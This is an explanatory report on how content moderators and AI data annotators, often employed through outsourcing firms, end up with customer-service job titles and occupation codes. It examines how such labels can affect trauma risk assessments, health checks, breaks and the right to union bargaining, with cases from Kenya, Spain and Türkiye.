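# Job titles and trauma protection in content moderation and data annotation

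## The work, the workers and why a job title matters

Content moderators review what people post online against a platform's rules or the law and decide whether it stays up. Data annotators label text, images, audio or video so that developers can use it to train or test AI systems. Both jobs can expose workers to depictions of killings, sexual abuse and self-harm day after day. Platforms and AI developers buy much of this labour from business process outsourcing firms (BPOs), some of which mainly run call centres. Some workers' contracts describe them as customer service staff. Researchers have suggested that this description can leave workers without protection against psychological harm, but the direct evidence is still thin.

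### What moderators and annotators do

Moderators mostly review posts that users have reported or automated filters have flagged. The posts go into a queue, and a moderator checks each one against a set of guidelines, then takes it down or leaves it up. *Occupational Safety and Health Risks of Online Content Review Work*, a case study by the European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes this process using literature up to about 2021. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026), a worker-led report on eleven people, distinguishes moderators from trust and safety workers, who deal directly with users in danger of suicide or self-harm, and from quality analysts, who work on accuracy under the platform's guidelines.

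*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a psychological study of moderators, accepted participants regardless of job title. They had to sort flagged content for at least six hours a week, have done so for three months, and expect some of it to be distressing. A customer service representative could meet these criteria, as could many people who have never called themselves moderators.

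Annotation covers a wider range of tasks than content moderation, many of them harmless. Annotators mark the sentiment of a sentence, draw outlines around objects for self-driving cars, or transcribe speech. Once developers have trained a model, other workers check its outputs. But developers also need labelled examples of the worst material to train automatic filters. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) describes people who sort graphic and hateful content to train the systems that keep it from other users.

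Content moderation and data annotation overlap. When a moderator marks a video as a beheading, that decision also produces a label that a developer can use as training data. In *The human cogs in the AI machine*, Rani and Williams treat content moderation as one of four uses of AI that depend on data labour, alongside large language models, autonomous cars and medical diagnostics. Workers may not know which job they are doing. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty for *The People Behind the Screens*. Moderators believed they were training AI, but none of those the union spoke to had heard from an employer what the labels were for.

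A task that sounds harmless can also contain harmful content. EU-OSHA repeats the account of Kristy Milland, a platform worker who opened a task and found stills from ISIS videos, with instructions much like those for any other photo-tagging job. The task description was accurate, but it left out what the images showed.

### From the client company to the worker

A client company (the platform or AI developer) usually pays an outsourcing firm, which employs the worker. According to UNI Global Union, the client still largely determines the training, review policies, software and performance targets. So the company that decides what the worker sees is usually not the one that writes the job title, and each company has a reason to think the other has dealt with the hazard.

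GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) goes further and argues that client companies use these layers deliberately, to distance themselves from liability. Lower wages alone would explain most outsourcing. The effect on a worker with a complaint is much the same either way, and it is hard for workers to ask a client for better protection when they don't know who the client is. Du and Okolo cite an investigation of Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology firms.

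*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) is the fullest recent account of the industry. The Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, wrote it for GIZ, Germany's development agency, drawing on 38 expert interviews, three regional consultations and secondary research. Its list of business models comes mainly from earlier academic work. The report is useful for understanding how the industry is organised, but it can't be used to estimate how common a practice is, because the researchers drew no sample of workers.

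Online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Appen post small tasks to people anywhere in the world, pay by the task and treat the workers as independent contractors. Some platforms add training modules and offer better-paid, more skilled annotation. Other firms have offices and supervisors, and hire most of their employees on short contracts. Some of these firms, such as Sama and CloudFactory, specialise in data for AI, while general outsourcing firms sell annotation alongside customer service, logistics and human resources. Technology companies also keep small teams of their own or run internal task platforms that outside vendors staff. Uber has begun to offer drivers in twelve Indian cities data-labelling tasks on the side.

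Customer-service titles are easiest to explain in general outsourcing firms. GIZ reports that the Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia expanded from call centre work into annotation and moderation, and EU-OSHA lists call centres among the four settings where content is reviewed. A firm may put new moderators on the pay grades it already has for telephone agents. The titles would then reflect administrative habit rather than a plan to hide anything, though no one has traced their origin.

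The other large centres are India, Pakistan and Bangladesh; Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa; and, mostly through platforms, Venezuela and Argentina. Most workers are between 20 and 35, and many have degrees. Differences in pay explain much of why the work is done in these countries. GIZ cites press reports that contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work earned less than $2.

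### One shift

A moderator logs in to software chosen by the client and works through a queue of items. The moderator watches or reads each item, decides which rule it breaks, if any, and selects a label before the next one opens. In India, moderators routinely received about 1,500 items for an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds per item without breaks, according to research by Tania Chatterjee summarised in the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Chatterjee watched moderators over shared screens and saw them pick the items they could judge fastest and leave the complicated ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it.

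IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025) includes testimony from a moderator in Colombia who reported handling 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at seven to twelve seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at twelve seconds each would take only three hours and twenty minutes, which is less than a working day. The seven to twelve seconds are probably a target for each decision, and the testimony does not account for the rest of the shift.

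Workers have to be accurate as well as fast, and GIZ reports that employers often demand accuracy of 98 or 99 per cent. Under a 98 per cent target, an Indian moderator with 1,500 items a day could make at most 30 mistakes if every decision were checked. Employers monitor the room with cameras and use software that records each action, measures "average handling time" and flags inactivity. A worker who falls short can lose a bonus, and many of the moderators who spoke to UNI Global Union said that bonuses made up as much as half of their pay.

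These targets affect how much a person sees and how clearly. Moderators told the union that they ran videos at double or triple speed to keep up. Some switched off a tool that blurred graphic images because they could not label blurred images precisely and their scores dropped. At some companies, moderators who made a wrong decision had to watch the same material again until they got it right.

Much of this testimony comes from *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), an investigation for which the human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. GIZ takes its details of surveillance and penalties from it, UNI Global Union also draws on it, and the Colombian moderator was speaking to Equidem. People who talk to campaigning organisations may also have worse experiences than their colleagues. However, Chatterjee's separate research supports the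 basic picture of a long queue and a few seconds for each item.

### Trauma, burnout and risk

Four terms come up constantly in discussions of this work, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness after trauma. The diagnosis can apply to moderators even though they work safely at a desk. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual counts repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events, including exposure through electronic media at work. Only a small minority of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD, about 4 per cent in one estimate they cite. But when someone's exposure came through a screen, the clinician has to know that the viewing was part of the job, so what the job involved matters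 to the diagnosis.

Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering. The symptoms need not be severe or numerous enough for a diagnosis of PTSD, although the same person can have both. UNI Global Union prefers the term "vicarious trauma" for roughly the same thing.

Burnout is a separate problem, which the World Health Organization's classification of diseases describes as exhaustion, growing distance from or cynicism about one's job, and reduced effectiveness at it. The American Medical Association stresses that the classification treats burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and that a doctor should first rule out adjustment, anxiety and mood disorders. A telephone agent can burn out from handling billing complaints without ever seeing a violent image. An employer who thinks of moderators as telephone agents may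 therefore expect and find burnout but never ask about symptoms of trauma such as nightmares.

A psychosocial risk is any risk to mental or physical health that arises from the content, pace or organisation of work. It comes from the job rather than the person, and it exists before anyone falls ill. The International Labour Organization (ILO) published a report on such risks in April 2026, and British Safety Council's *ILO report* summarises them as a matter of how employers design, organise and manage work. EAOHP's *ILO Report on “Ensuring a healthy psychosocial working environment” Launch* (2026), a notice from the European academy for occupational health psychology, gives excessive demands, unclear roles and lack of support as examples. A moderator may face all of these in addition to the images they review. An employer can look for psychosocial risks in advance, but only by examining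 the work people actually do.

### Title and employment status

A job title describes what a worker does, while employment status is whether the worker is legally an employee or an independent contractor. Either can be wrong, and campaigners sometimes call both errors "misclassification", which makes it easy to propose the remedy for one as a fix for the other.

Employment status determines whether a worker has an employer with duties to them. EU-OSHA notes that platforms generally treat content reviewers as self-employed, and that safety law in many EU countries covers self-employed people only partly or not at all. Experts GIZ consulted about South Asia said that contractor status is widespread there and leaves workers without the minimum wage or social security. An accurate job title would not help these workers much, because there could still be nobody obliged to assess the trauma.

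A customer service representative at an outsourcing firm, unlike many platform workers, has a contract with an employer who, in most countries, has some duty to keep staff safe. But the paperwork may not show that this employee watches violent videos. Giving every platform worker employee status would not solve this problem.

### Who notices the risk?

When an employer has written "customer service" in a worker's file, who notices that the job carries a risk of trauma?

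The question comes from a small study, *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers helped five former workers use European data protection law to demand their own employment records. Two of the three who had worked for Teleperformance in Kenya were customer service representatives on paper, though one of them had answered calls as well as moderating. The researchers argue that workers without a clear description of their tasks lose recognition of the health risks, "potentially" making them ineligible for mandatory breaks or trauma-informed counselling. That caution is warranted, because a study of five workers could not compare the protection that people with different titles received, and this one did not try to.

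In the proposed chain of events, the employer first records a customer-service title. Whoever writes the risk assessment (the employer's written examination of a job's hazards and the measures they require) works from that title and assesses the hazards of a telephone job, such as headsets and angry callers. Because the assessment does not mention traumatic material, the employer sees no need for breaks, counselling or a limit on exposure. When the worker develops PTSD years later and claims compensation, the insurer finds a record of a job that does not normally cause the condition.

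The chain is plausible, but any link could fail. A safety officer might assess the risk by looking at workers' screens rather than their titles. The client might require counselling for everyone on the project, whatever their grade. A court might decide a claim on the worker's tasks and ignore the title. Each link needs its own evidence, because even strong proof that moderation harms people would not establish any of them. The evidence needed is risk assessments from firms that use both kinds of title, a comparison of the breaks and counselling that differently titled workers get, and decisions on compensation claims.

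There is also reason to doubt that an accurate title is enough. The two Sama workers whom Tighanimine and colleagues assisted had the title "Content Moderator" in at least some of their documents. IHRB reports that more than 140 former Facebook moderators from Sama's site in Nairobi have sued Meta and Sama, alleging PTSD, anxiety and depression. The titles of most of the claimants are not public, but Meta and Sama almost certainly knew that they were moderating content.

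## Finding out what the job is behind the title

Tighanimine and colleagues assisted two workers in Kenya who had almost the same job title, "Swahili customer service representative grade A" and "customer service representative grade 1A". The grade A worker moderated content and trained new moderators, despite being told when hired that the job would only involve translating text. The grade 1A worker also answered calls for companies such as Zalando, an online clothes shop. Nobody could have told from the contracts which of them did customer service work.

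### Four labels for one worker

People who talk about a moderator's "job title" may mean any of four labels, which different people assign for different reasons.

The employer chooses the title in an advertisement or contract. Recruiters often write the advertisement while personnel staff write the contract, so the two titles can differ. An employer can also be inconsistent across its contract documents. Sama put "Content Moderator" in an offer letter and a contract extension but left it out of the main contract.

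A worker's pay grade determines their wage. A collective agreement negotiated by a union normally describes the work in each grade, so workers can compare that description with their own jobs. But "A" and "1A" were Teleperformance's own grades, and neither worker's papers described the work those grades covered.

An occupation code is a number that statisticians and public agencies use to group similar jobs. Sometimes the employer picks the code, and sometimes a survey interviewer picks it based on a worker's answers. WorkForce West Virginia (2024), the state's employment agency, tells employers to look for the title that best fits the "highest skilled job" an employee performs.

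An industry code applies to a whole company, so moderators and accountants on the same payroll share it. A firm that earns most of its money from telephone support can have a call-centre code (82.20 in the European Union's system) even if a whole floor of its staff moderates videos. One Barcelona firm that moderated for Facebook, for instance, began in call centres.

These labels can differ without anyone having made a mistake. An accountant at a call centre has a call-centre industry code, which does no harm. Problems arise when someone uses a label for a purpose it doesn't suit, such as deciding who needs a trauma assessment. Some workers have fewer than four labels. GIZ reports that many data workers have no written terms of employment, so they have no contract title to dispute.

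### Three advertisements

In May 2024 Majorel, an outsourcing firm that Teleperformance had bought the year before, advertised a job in Waterloo, Ontario. Job Bank, the Canadian government's employment site, listed Majorel's *customer service representative* (2024) post under the heading "customer service representative - call centre". The position summary doesn't mention telephone calls, and the work was screening social media for "abusive, violent, maliciously false or other inappropriate content".

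It is hard to tell where this label came from. Job Bank took the post from Monster, a commercial jobs site, where the title was "Social Media Content Moderator( CSR) In Office". CSR is a common abbreviation for customer service representative. Software at one of the two sites may have matched "CSR" to the nearest standard title, or Majorel may have added it because its moderators were on a customer-service grade.

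Concentrix, another large outsourcing firm, advertised a job in Mississauga, Ontario, with an accurate title, *Content Moderator (Bilingual: Turkish/English)*, but a misleading introduction. It filed the job under "Customer Service and Support" and began with what seems to be a stock paragraph about someone who deals with customers by phone or online and solves routine problems. The list of duties further down ends with delivering "expert customer experiences…with a smile", but it also includes checking products offered for sale against the client's policies, making independent decisions about users' behaviour, and handling material that may be graphic, violent or hateful.

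The recruitment firm Cross Border Talents advertised for a "Content Moderator for Social Media" for the Dutch market in a post with "customer care" in its web address. The firm specialises in engineers, IT staff and multilingual customer support, so it probably put moderation in the closest category.

An advertisement can be good evidence of what an employer knew. Concentrix wanted applicants who were "mentally and emotionally able to handle offensive or disturbing behavior, language, and content", so it could hardly claim later that it hadn't expected distressing material. But an advertisement doesn't prove what the contract said, and none of these three comes with the contract that followed.

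Three posts with clashing labels also don't show how common the clash is. Some outsourcing firms recruit moderators under that name. *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)* (Torralba, Savio and colleagues, 2023) tested a hiring questionnaire on people applying to the outsourcing firm TaskUs for a content moderator position. The accurate title evidently did not deter the 3,356 applicants, nearly all of them in the Philippines, who completed the questionnaire in December 2021 and January 2022.

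### Recruited for a call centre

Most workers' accounts of customer-service titles come from Nairobi. Gebrekidan (2024), in *Content moderation*, collected testimony from more than fifteen people, mainly her former colleagues at Sama, where she had moderated Facebook posts. One man recalled, "I was told I would be working in a call center." He had heard about the job from a friend, so the mistake may have been the friend's. Suleiman and El-Usman (2023), in *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*, talked to moderators in Kenya and wrote that recruiters typically advertise for call centre agents, especially when they need speakers of languages such as Zulu and Hausa. Their article is an opinion piece and does not reproduce any of the advertisements.

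The best-documented case comes from openDemocracy's investigation of Teleperformance's Nairobi office, which ZAM republished. One former employee showed reporters two letters, the first offering a job as a customer service representative and the second "transferring" them to content moderation. The worker needed the money and felt unable to quit. In all, four current and former employees described similar experiences. The brother of Ladi Olubunmi, a Nigerian moderator who died in Nairobi in 2025, said the company had promised her work as a receptionist. Two other moderators had applied for moderation jobs, but they knew of colleagues who felt deceived.

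Teleperformance denies using fake jobs to recruit moderators. It told openDemocracy that it briefs employees clearly on their work at every stage of hiring, and that it has never recruited expatriates in Kenya as receptionists. In a separate response about moderators in Ghana, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ghana* reproduces, the company said its interviews, contracts and training are open about what moderators might see. The Kenyan papers that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered can't settle the matter, because they refer to an attached job description that Teleperformance did not send.

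Most of this testimony concerns recruitment. A firm can mislead someone about a job and still record it accurately afterwards. Once Teleperformance had issued the transfer letter, for example, it had a record that the worker was in moderation. The evidence that a customer-service title stayed in a firm's records while the person worked as a moderator is more limited, and consists mainly of the two sets of papers from Kenya.

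### Where occupation codes put moderators and annotators

Official systems are meant to classify people by their work, not by the employer's job title. The European Commission's *Occupation*, a reference page for the ESCO classification of skills and occupations, defines an occupation as a group of jobs with similar tasks and skills, and warns against confusing it with a job title. *About the National Occupational Classification*, from Canada's employment ministry (ESDC), describes a system that also groups jobs by how similar the work is.

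American guidance is more practical. Under the instructions on O*NET OnLine, a public database of occupations, users who find a matching title should compare it with the description and tasks before accepting it. Anyone who classifies a moderator by the title "customer service representative" alone has skipped this comparison.

Even a careful coder will struggle to classify people who review online content. According to OSHwiki, EU-OSHA's online encyclopedia, labour force and business surveys in the EU and internationally have no distinct occupation or industry code for them. There are also no official figures for how many people do this work. Most statistics probably count moderators among people who do other jobs.

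The occupational group a moderator is placed in depends on the coder. ESCO builds on the International Labour Organization's classification, ISCO, in which the first digit shows the broad type of work. A coder might treat moderation as customer service, which Barcelona Activa's *Methodological note on the Occupations Catalogue* shows in group 42, among administrative support staff. Another might decide that a moderator is closer to an online community manager, who runs forums and social media groups. World Of Taxonomy's *online community manager* page, which copies ESCO's entry, matches that job to ISCO code 2432, for public relations professionals. The same moderator could therefore count as a clerk or as a professional, and the work of both groups has little to do with watching recordings of killings.

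England's training standards have a similar gap. Skills England's *Digital community manager* lists "Consumer experience representative" as a typical title for the job. The careers site LCR Be More lists warning, suspending or banning users who break the rules as one skill alongside data analysis and messaging the community. The standard suits someone who runs a games forum and occasionally bans a user, but it would be a poor guide to the work of someone who spends eight-hour shifts reviewing reported videos.

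Canada's classification contains about 40,000 job titles, and ESDC's *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges that the index is not complete. Someone whose title is missing has to identify the broad type of work and the level of training and responsibility, then read the descriptions of the occupations that remain. This procedure is sensible, but an employer with "customer service representative" on file has no reason to follow it, because that title already has an entry.

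Annotators are no easier to classify. The obvious ISCO category is data entry clerk (code 4132), which the ILO intended for people who key figures into databases. That work is similar to transcribing receipts but very different from labelling sexual abuse. Annotation jobs also often have neutral titles, so the person coding the occupation may see no reason to ask what the data contains.

New occupations take years to get a code. Statistics Canada revises the structure of the Canadian system every ten years, most recently in 2021, and makes smaller updates roughly every year in between. The current American codes come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Standard Occupational Classification Manual* (2018), and the next revision is planned for 2028. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* explains how members of the public can propose changes,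 and moderators' unions could use this process.

ESCO can be updated faster. In May 2024 the Commission added 35 occupations to it, partly by using AI to extract occupation and skill terms from online job advertisements. This method could help moderators whose employers advertise the work accurately, but software that reads advertisements like Majorel's may classify moderation as a type of customer service.

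### Why customer service?

Part of the answer is the job's history. Torralba and colleagues, a team mostly from TaskUs, write that social networks first gave the job of reviewing users' posts to their existing support or community staff, as an extra duty. They cite no source for this background, but they work in the industry, and the account is believable because support agents already read users' complaints and were the natural people to look at the posts in question.

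The work then grew, and outsourcing firms organised it like telephone support. OSHwiki describes large moderation offices in the 2010s that resembled call centres. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderation* page describes the same arrangement at today's big contractors, with close surveillance and much secrecy. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) reports that the union Çağrı-İş, which organised workers at the outsourcing firm Telus in Türkiye, represents both call centre workers and content moderators.

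That much is documented, but the reuse of telephone agents' grades is still an inference, though a reasonable one. Torralba and colleagues say that most hiring tests in outsourcing are generic, covering skills such as language comprehension and computer use. If a firm selects moderators and telephone agents with the same test, it can give them the same title without further thought. Both jobs also require particular languages, so a recruiter who has spent years finding Dutch or Swahili speakers for helplines will look for moderators in the same places, perhaps with the same template.

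A less innocent explanation is that employers want to keep the work secret. Moderators in Ghana say their employer told them not to tell even their families that they moderated Meta's content. Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees as well as business secrets. Sama also gave one moderator a job description without the words "content moderation". Her listed duties were to "assist our community" and "resolve inquiries empathetically", and only a phrase about "reports of potentially abusive content" hinted at what she would see.

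None of this shows that firms choose customer-service titles to hide the work. Sama was secretive but still wrote "Content Moderator" in its offer letters. A firm that wants to protect a client's identity can leave out the client's name and keep an accurate title.

The pay figures don't show that companies save money by giving moderators customer-service titles, because no one has published a comparison of pay under different titles for the same moderation work at the same firm and time. The two Teleperformance workers with customer-service titles earned 30,000 and 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month, while the two Sama moderators earned 40,000 plus an allowance of 20,000. But Gebrekidan reports that Sama added 20,000 shillings after *Time* magazine exposed its working conditions, so bad publicity may explain the gap better than the title does. Teleperformance also paid other moderators in Nairobi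 about 50,000, according to appointment letters that openDemocracy saw.

Habit probably explains most of these titles. Misleading recruitment may better explain the case of the two letters, though Teleperformance disputes it.

### A test based on the work

An employer, safety inspector or lawyer can get behind all four labels by looking at records that moderation produces anyway.

1. Write down the duties. Ask the worker and the supervisor separately what happens in a normal shift, then compare their answers with any job description. Look for what the person does to the material. Someone who checks "reports of potentially abusive content" is moderating, whatever the document calls it.

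2. List the queues the worker can open. A queue named "self-harm" or "graphic violence" shows what the client expects to send there. If the names are only numbers or project codes, ask the client which reports go into each one.

3. Get the tool logs. Sama's moderators had to enter an activity code when they started production and spend eight hours a day in Meta's Single Review Tool, with about 50 seconds for each item. Records like these can show how long a person spent on each kind of task.

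4. Look at the training material. A module on child abuse or suicide is strong evidence that the employer expected such content. A mild course is weak evidence that the content is mild. Former Sama moderators told Gebrekidan that their three weeks of training had shown them only "the tip of the iceberg".

5. Take a random sample of items from the live queues, spread over several weeks and different shifts. To spare another person from watching them, start by counting the labels that moderators have already applied. Labels will miss some distressing items, such as war footage that the rules allow, so the sample also has to include posts that stayed up.

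6. Work out the share of time spent on each task, and put the number of distressing items next to it.

The logs may be difficult to obtain. The client often owns the software, so the outsourcing firm may not have all the data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* page carries an account from Kauna Malgwi, a former Sama moderator, who asked Facebook for her data and was surprised to receive some, which Sama had apparently passed on. Records are also deleted over time. Teleperformance told one former worker that it deletes training, attendance and computer-use records once someone's account has been inactive for more than 12 or 20 months. A moderator who develops symptoms two years after leaving may find that the best evidence has been deleted.

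Workers can keep some evidence themselves. Archer (2026), in *How tech workers can spot deceptive recruitment in Kenya*, advises them to save job offers, contracts and recruitment messages. A private note of the hours they spend on each type of task would help with the last step of the test. It is probably safer than copying the client's material, because the non-disclosure agreements are so broad.

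The test is most useful for mixed jobs like that of the grade 1A worker in Kenya. Suppose someone answers customers' messages for six hours of an eight-hour shift and reviews reported posts for the other two. At 50 seconds a post, the worker reviews 144 posts a shift. If one in ten is graphic, that is about 14 graphic posts a shift, roughly 70 in a five-day week and more than 3,000 in a year. The test needs to cover the customer messages too, since some users write in to threaten suicide.

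This job is three-quarters customer service by time, so "customer service representative" is a fair title for it. Under West Virginia's rule, the answer would depend on which task takes more skill, which is open to dispute. Neither approach measures what the worker sees. A better entry in the file, and one a safety officer can plan from, would be "customer service representative, with about two hours a shift reviewing reported posts, around 14 of them graphic". The numbers will need updating, though, because Teleperformance's Kenyan contracts let managers change a worker's duties at their discretion, and a client can send different material to the same queue from week to week.

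## What the classification changes: risk assessment, health checks, breaks and bargaining

An accurate entry in a worker's file protects the worker only if someone acts on it. In most safety systems, the risk assessment determines what training, health checks and breaks a job requires. A moderator with a customer-service title can therefore lose these protections if the title misleads whoever writes the assessment. The moderator can also lose them if a law or agreement ties a benefit to the title itself. Each case needs different evidence.

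### From the job to the protection

The European Union's basic workplace safety law, Directive 89/391 of 1989, requires employers to evaluate the risks to their workers, keep a written assessment that covers any groups exposed to particular risks, and choose measures to address what they find. Employers should avoid risks if they can, tackle the rest at source, and put protection for everyone ahead of advice or equipment for individuals. They also have to adapt the work to the person, partly to reduce monotonous work and work at a fixed pace, both common in moderation queues.

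Other protections depend on these findings. Workers must receive training specific to their job when they start, and again when the employer transfers them or changes the job. They are entitled to health surveillance (repeated health checks) suited to the risks they face. The directive doesn't specify how long breaks must be, so an employer adds breaks as a remedy for a hazard it has identified.

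Some protections apply whether or not anyone notices the trauma. A second directive, 90/270, requires periodic breaks or changes of activity for people who regularly work at screens, and gives them a right to eye tests. Moderators qualify whatever their job title. In Kenya, where the best evidence of customer-service titles comes from, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 2007 also requires risk assessments. The two Teleperformance workers with customer-service titles were therefore within the scope of such rules.

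A job title is most likely to cause trouble at the start of a risk assessment. An assessor can watch thirty people work, but has to sort three thousand into groups and observe a few from each. Titles and pay grades are the obvious way to sort them. If moderators share a grade with telephone agents, the assessor may never observe a moderator. The occupational doctor, who often works for an outside company, may then choose health examinations based on the employer's list of jobs.

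Workers can also miss out on protection when their duties change. The moderator in Nairobi who received a letter "transferring" them to content moderation had a record of the change, and a law like the EU's requires new training after a transfer. Someone who moves from telephones to moderation on the same grade may have no such letter, so nothing in the personnel system would prompt the employer to retrain them or reassess the risks.

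This is an inference from how large firms manage safety. Nobody has compared the assessments of moderators under different titles at the same firm, but it is possible to compare what the two kinds of assessment would contain.

### One worker, two files

Call centres have plenty of guidance to draw on. Carrillo Castrillo, Onieva Giménez and colleagues (2019) wrote a prevention guide for the sector in Andalusia, *Guía de Buenas Prácticas para la Prevención de Riesgos Emergentes*. They reviewed the research, analysed psychosocial assessments of 4,101 workers and asked nine experts to agree on measures. The hazards they describe include poor chairs, worn headset pads, colleagues' noise, eye strain, hoarseness, ringing in the ears and abuse from customers. Türkiye's labour ministry (Çalışma ve Sosyal Güvenlik Bakanlığı) lists similar damage to wrists, vocal cords, hearing and eyesight in its report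 on call-centre inspections, *Çağrı Merkezlerinde Çalışma Koşullarının İyileştirilmesine ve Sosyal Tarafların Bilinçlendirilmesine Yönelik Teftiş Programı*.

EU-OSHA lists some of the same hazards for content reviewers, who also sit for hours at a screen under constant monitoring. The agency adds exposure to violence, abuse and illegal material, which it links to PTSD. It also describes the strain of seeing a crime and being unable to act, and the isolation caused by non-disclosure agreements. Reviewers who see only abusive content also become less accurate, according to research the agency cites, so the hazard can make it harder to meet the targets that employers care about.

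Suppose Marta spends an eight-hour shift reviewing reported videos and never takes a call. The table compares what she might get if her employer classifies her as a telephone agent with what she might get as a content reviewer. The first column follows the Andalusian guide. EU-OSHA found hardly any safety measures on the platforms it studied, so most of the measures in the second column are inferred from its list of hazards.

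| | Filed as a telephone agent | Filed as a content reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazards | Voice strain, noise, hearing damage, posture, eye strain, abusive callers | Violent and illegal material, quotas, isolation, posture, eye strain |
| Training | Care of the voice, microphone position, handling difficult customers | What the queues contain, early symptoms of trauma, where to get help |
| Health checks | Sight, hearing and voice | Sight, plus questions about nightmares, intrusive memories and avoidance |
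| Breaks | Screen breaks and at least 35 seconds between calls | Screen breaks and time away after distressing items |
| When the material is abusive | Mute the caller, report the call, end it | Blur the video, skip it or pass it to someone else |

Marta gets a decent chair and an eye test under either classification. If she is classified as a telephone agent, she also gets a hearing test, which may be useful if she listens to videos through headphones, and a voice examination that she doesn't need. The 35-second gap between calls doesn't help her because she takes no calls.

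The last row matters most. The Andalusian guide recommends giving telephone agents the right to end an abusive call. Marta cannot end a video this way because she has to label it before the next one opens. An employer who classified her as a telephone agent could have an excellent written procedure for handling abuse that never applies to her.

An employer using the telephone file would still detect some of Marta's distress. The guide's researchers used FPSICO, a questionnaire from Spain's national workplace safety institute that covers nine psychosocial factors. Marta would probably score badly on one of them, psychological demands, which includes having to suppress emotions at work. But the guide's remedies include courses in negotiating with customers and keeping an emotional distance from them, so the employer could identify her problem and still choose the wrong remedy.

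Group results could hide her score as well. The guide reports that 42.6 per cent of the workers surveyed were at risk from psychological demands. Suppose an employer surveys 180 telephone agents, of whom the same share are at risk, and 20 moderators, all of whom are at risk. About 48 per cent of the combined group would be at risk. The guide's tables mark a factor in red only when the figure is more than half, so this one would stay green. In outsourced call centres the factor was already red, and an employer there could easily attribute the moderators' answers to rude customers.

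The guide also advises employers to write down the duties of each post and to repeat medical examinations when someone's tasks change. An employer who followed that advice would see that Marta's duties don't include answering the telephone.

### Spain's contact-centre agreement

Collective agreements can turn general safety duties into set break times and health examinations, so their job categories matter. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *III Convenio colectivo de ámbito estatal del sector de contact center* (2023) is the national agreement between Spain's contact-centre employers and two large unions, CCOO and UGT. It runs until 31 December 2026 and then renews yearly unless one side gives notice. Even after notice, its rules stay in force until the parties agree on new ones.

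The agreement binds firms whose business is providing contact-centre services to others. It defines these services as activities that aim to contact people, or to be contacted by them, by telephone or electronically. Its examples include sales, technical support, debt collection and back-office processing, and it also covers connected activities. The clauses on scope, grades, breaks and health don't mention moderation. A moderator who removes a video hasn't contacted anyone, although a firm or a union could argue that the work is back-office processing or a connected activity. The wording doesn't establish which agreement a particular moderation firm applied, even one that began in call centres.

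Firms have to classify people by the work they agreed to do or actually perform. If a job mixes the work of different groups, firms must classify it by its main duties. This should stop an employer from relying on a title alone, but no grade describes Marta's job. Telephone operators handle contacts by following set procedures. Specialists sell, chase debts, solve difficult technical or billing problems, or give professional support in fields such as tax and emergencies. Quality agents check the work of operators and specialists. Marta would most likely be graded as an operator, and a safety officer could not tell from that grade whether her job involves videos.

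If a worker spends six hours a day on customer messages and two on moderation, the main-duties rule would classify the job as customer service, which is reasonable for setting pay but not for deciding health checks.

The agreement's breaks are fairly generous. Staff who work between six and eight hours without a split shift get 20 minutes' rest, and operations staff at screens get another five minutes for every hour worked. Over eight hours that comes to about an hour, all of it paid. The company chooses the timing, but it cannot put the 20-minute break in the first two hours or the last ninety minutes, or move a screen pause by more than fifteen minutes. Workers cannot save up the pauses. These rules suit eye strain, but they don't tie breaks to what a worker has just seen. Someone who has just watched a killing may have to wait most of an hour for the next pause, or may have had one five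 minutes earlier.

Health checks are yearly, voluntary and paid for by the company. They include blood and urine tests, specialist examinations of the ears and throat, and the health ministry's screen-work protocol, which has a questionnaire on mental workload. None of them is a check for trauma. The agreement's minimum list of risks includes infections from shared headsets, contact with toner and very short gaps between automatically dialled calls. It also includes fatigue from mental demands, under psychosocial risks, but distressing content isn't on the list.

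This omission would not excuse an employer, because the list is only a minimum and the agreement also requires firms to follow Spain's general law on preventing workplace risks. But a busy assessor may treat the list as complete.

Two other clauses could counteract a misleading title. The firm must tell operations staff in writing, before the work starts, which client they are working for. It must also give workers' representatives details of the tasks it has promised the client and of the plans for coordinating safety. If those details include "review of reported videos", a representative can ask what the videos show, whatever the reviewers' grade.

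### The right to bargain in Türkiye

Classification can also decide which union, if any, can negotiate an agreement like Spain's. Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing firm, employs about 1,000 people in Türkiye to review TikTok videos. In TBIJ's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025), the union Çağrı-İş said it had signed up 60 per cent of the eligible workers by the summer of 2024. The labour ministry recognised the union, but Telus argued that it could not represent the company's staff because the sector had been reclassified.

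Everyone involved agreed that these people were moderators but disputed which industry they belonged to. A union may operate only in the sector it was founded for, as Türkiye's Court of Cassation explains in a ruling on another case (Yargıtay, 2026). The labour ministry determines which sector a workplace belongs to, and anyone affected has fifteen days after publication to challenge the decision in court. The process starts when the workplace registers and the authorities assign it a sector and code and notify the employer, according to Yargıtay's *İdari Kararla İşyerinin Girdiği İşkolunun Değiştirilemeyeceği* (2021).

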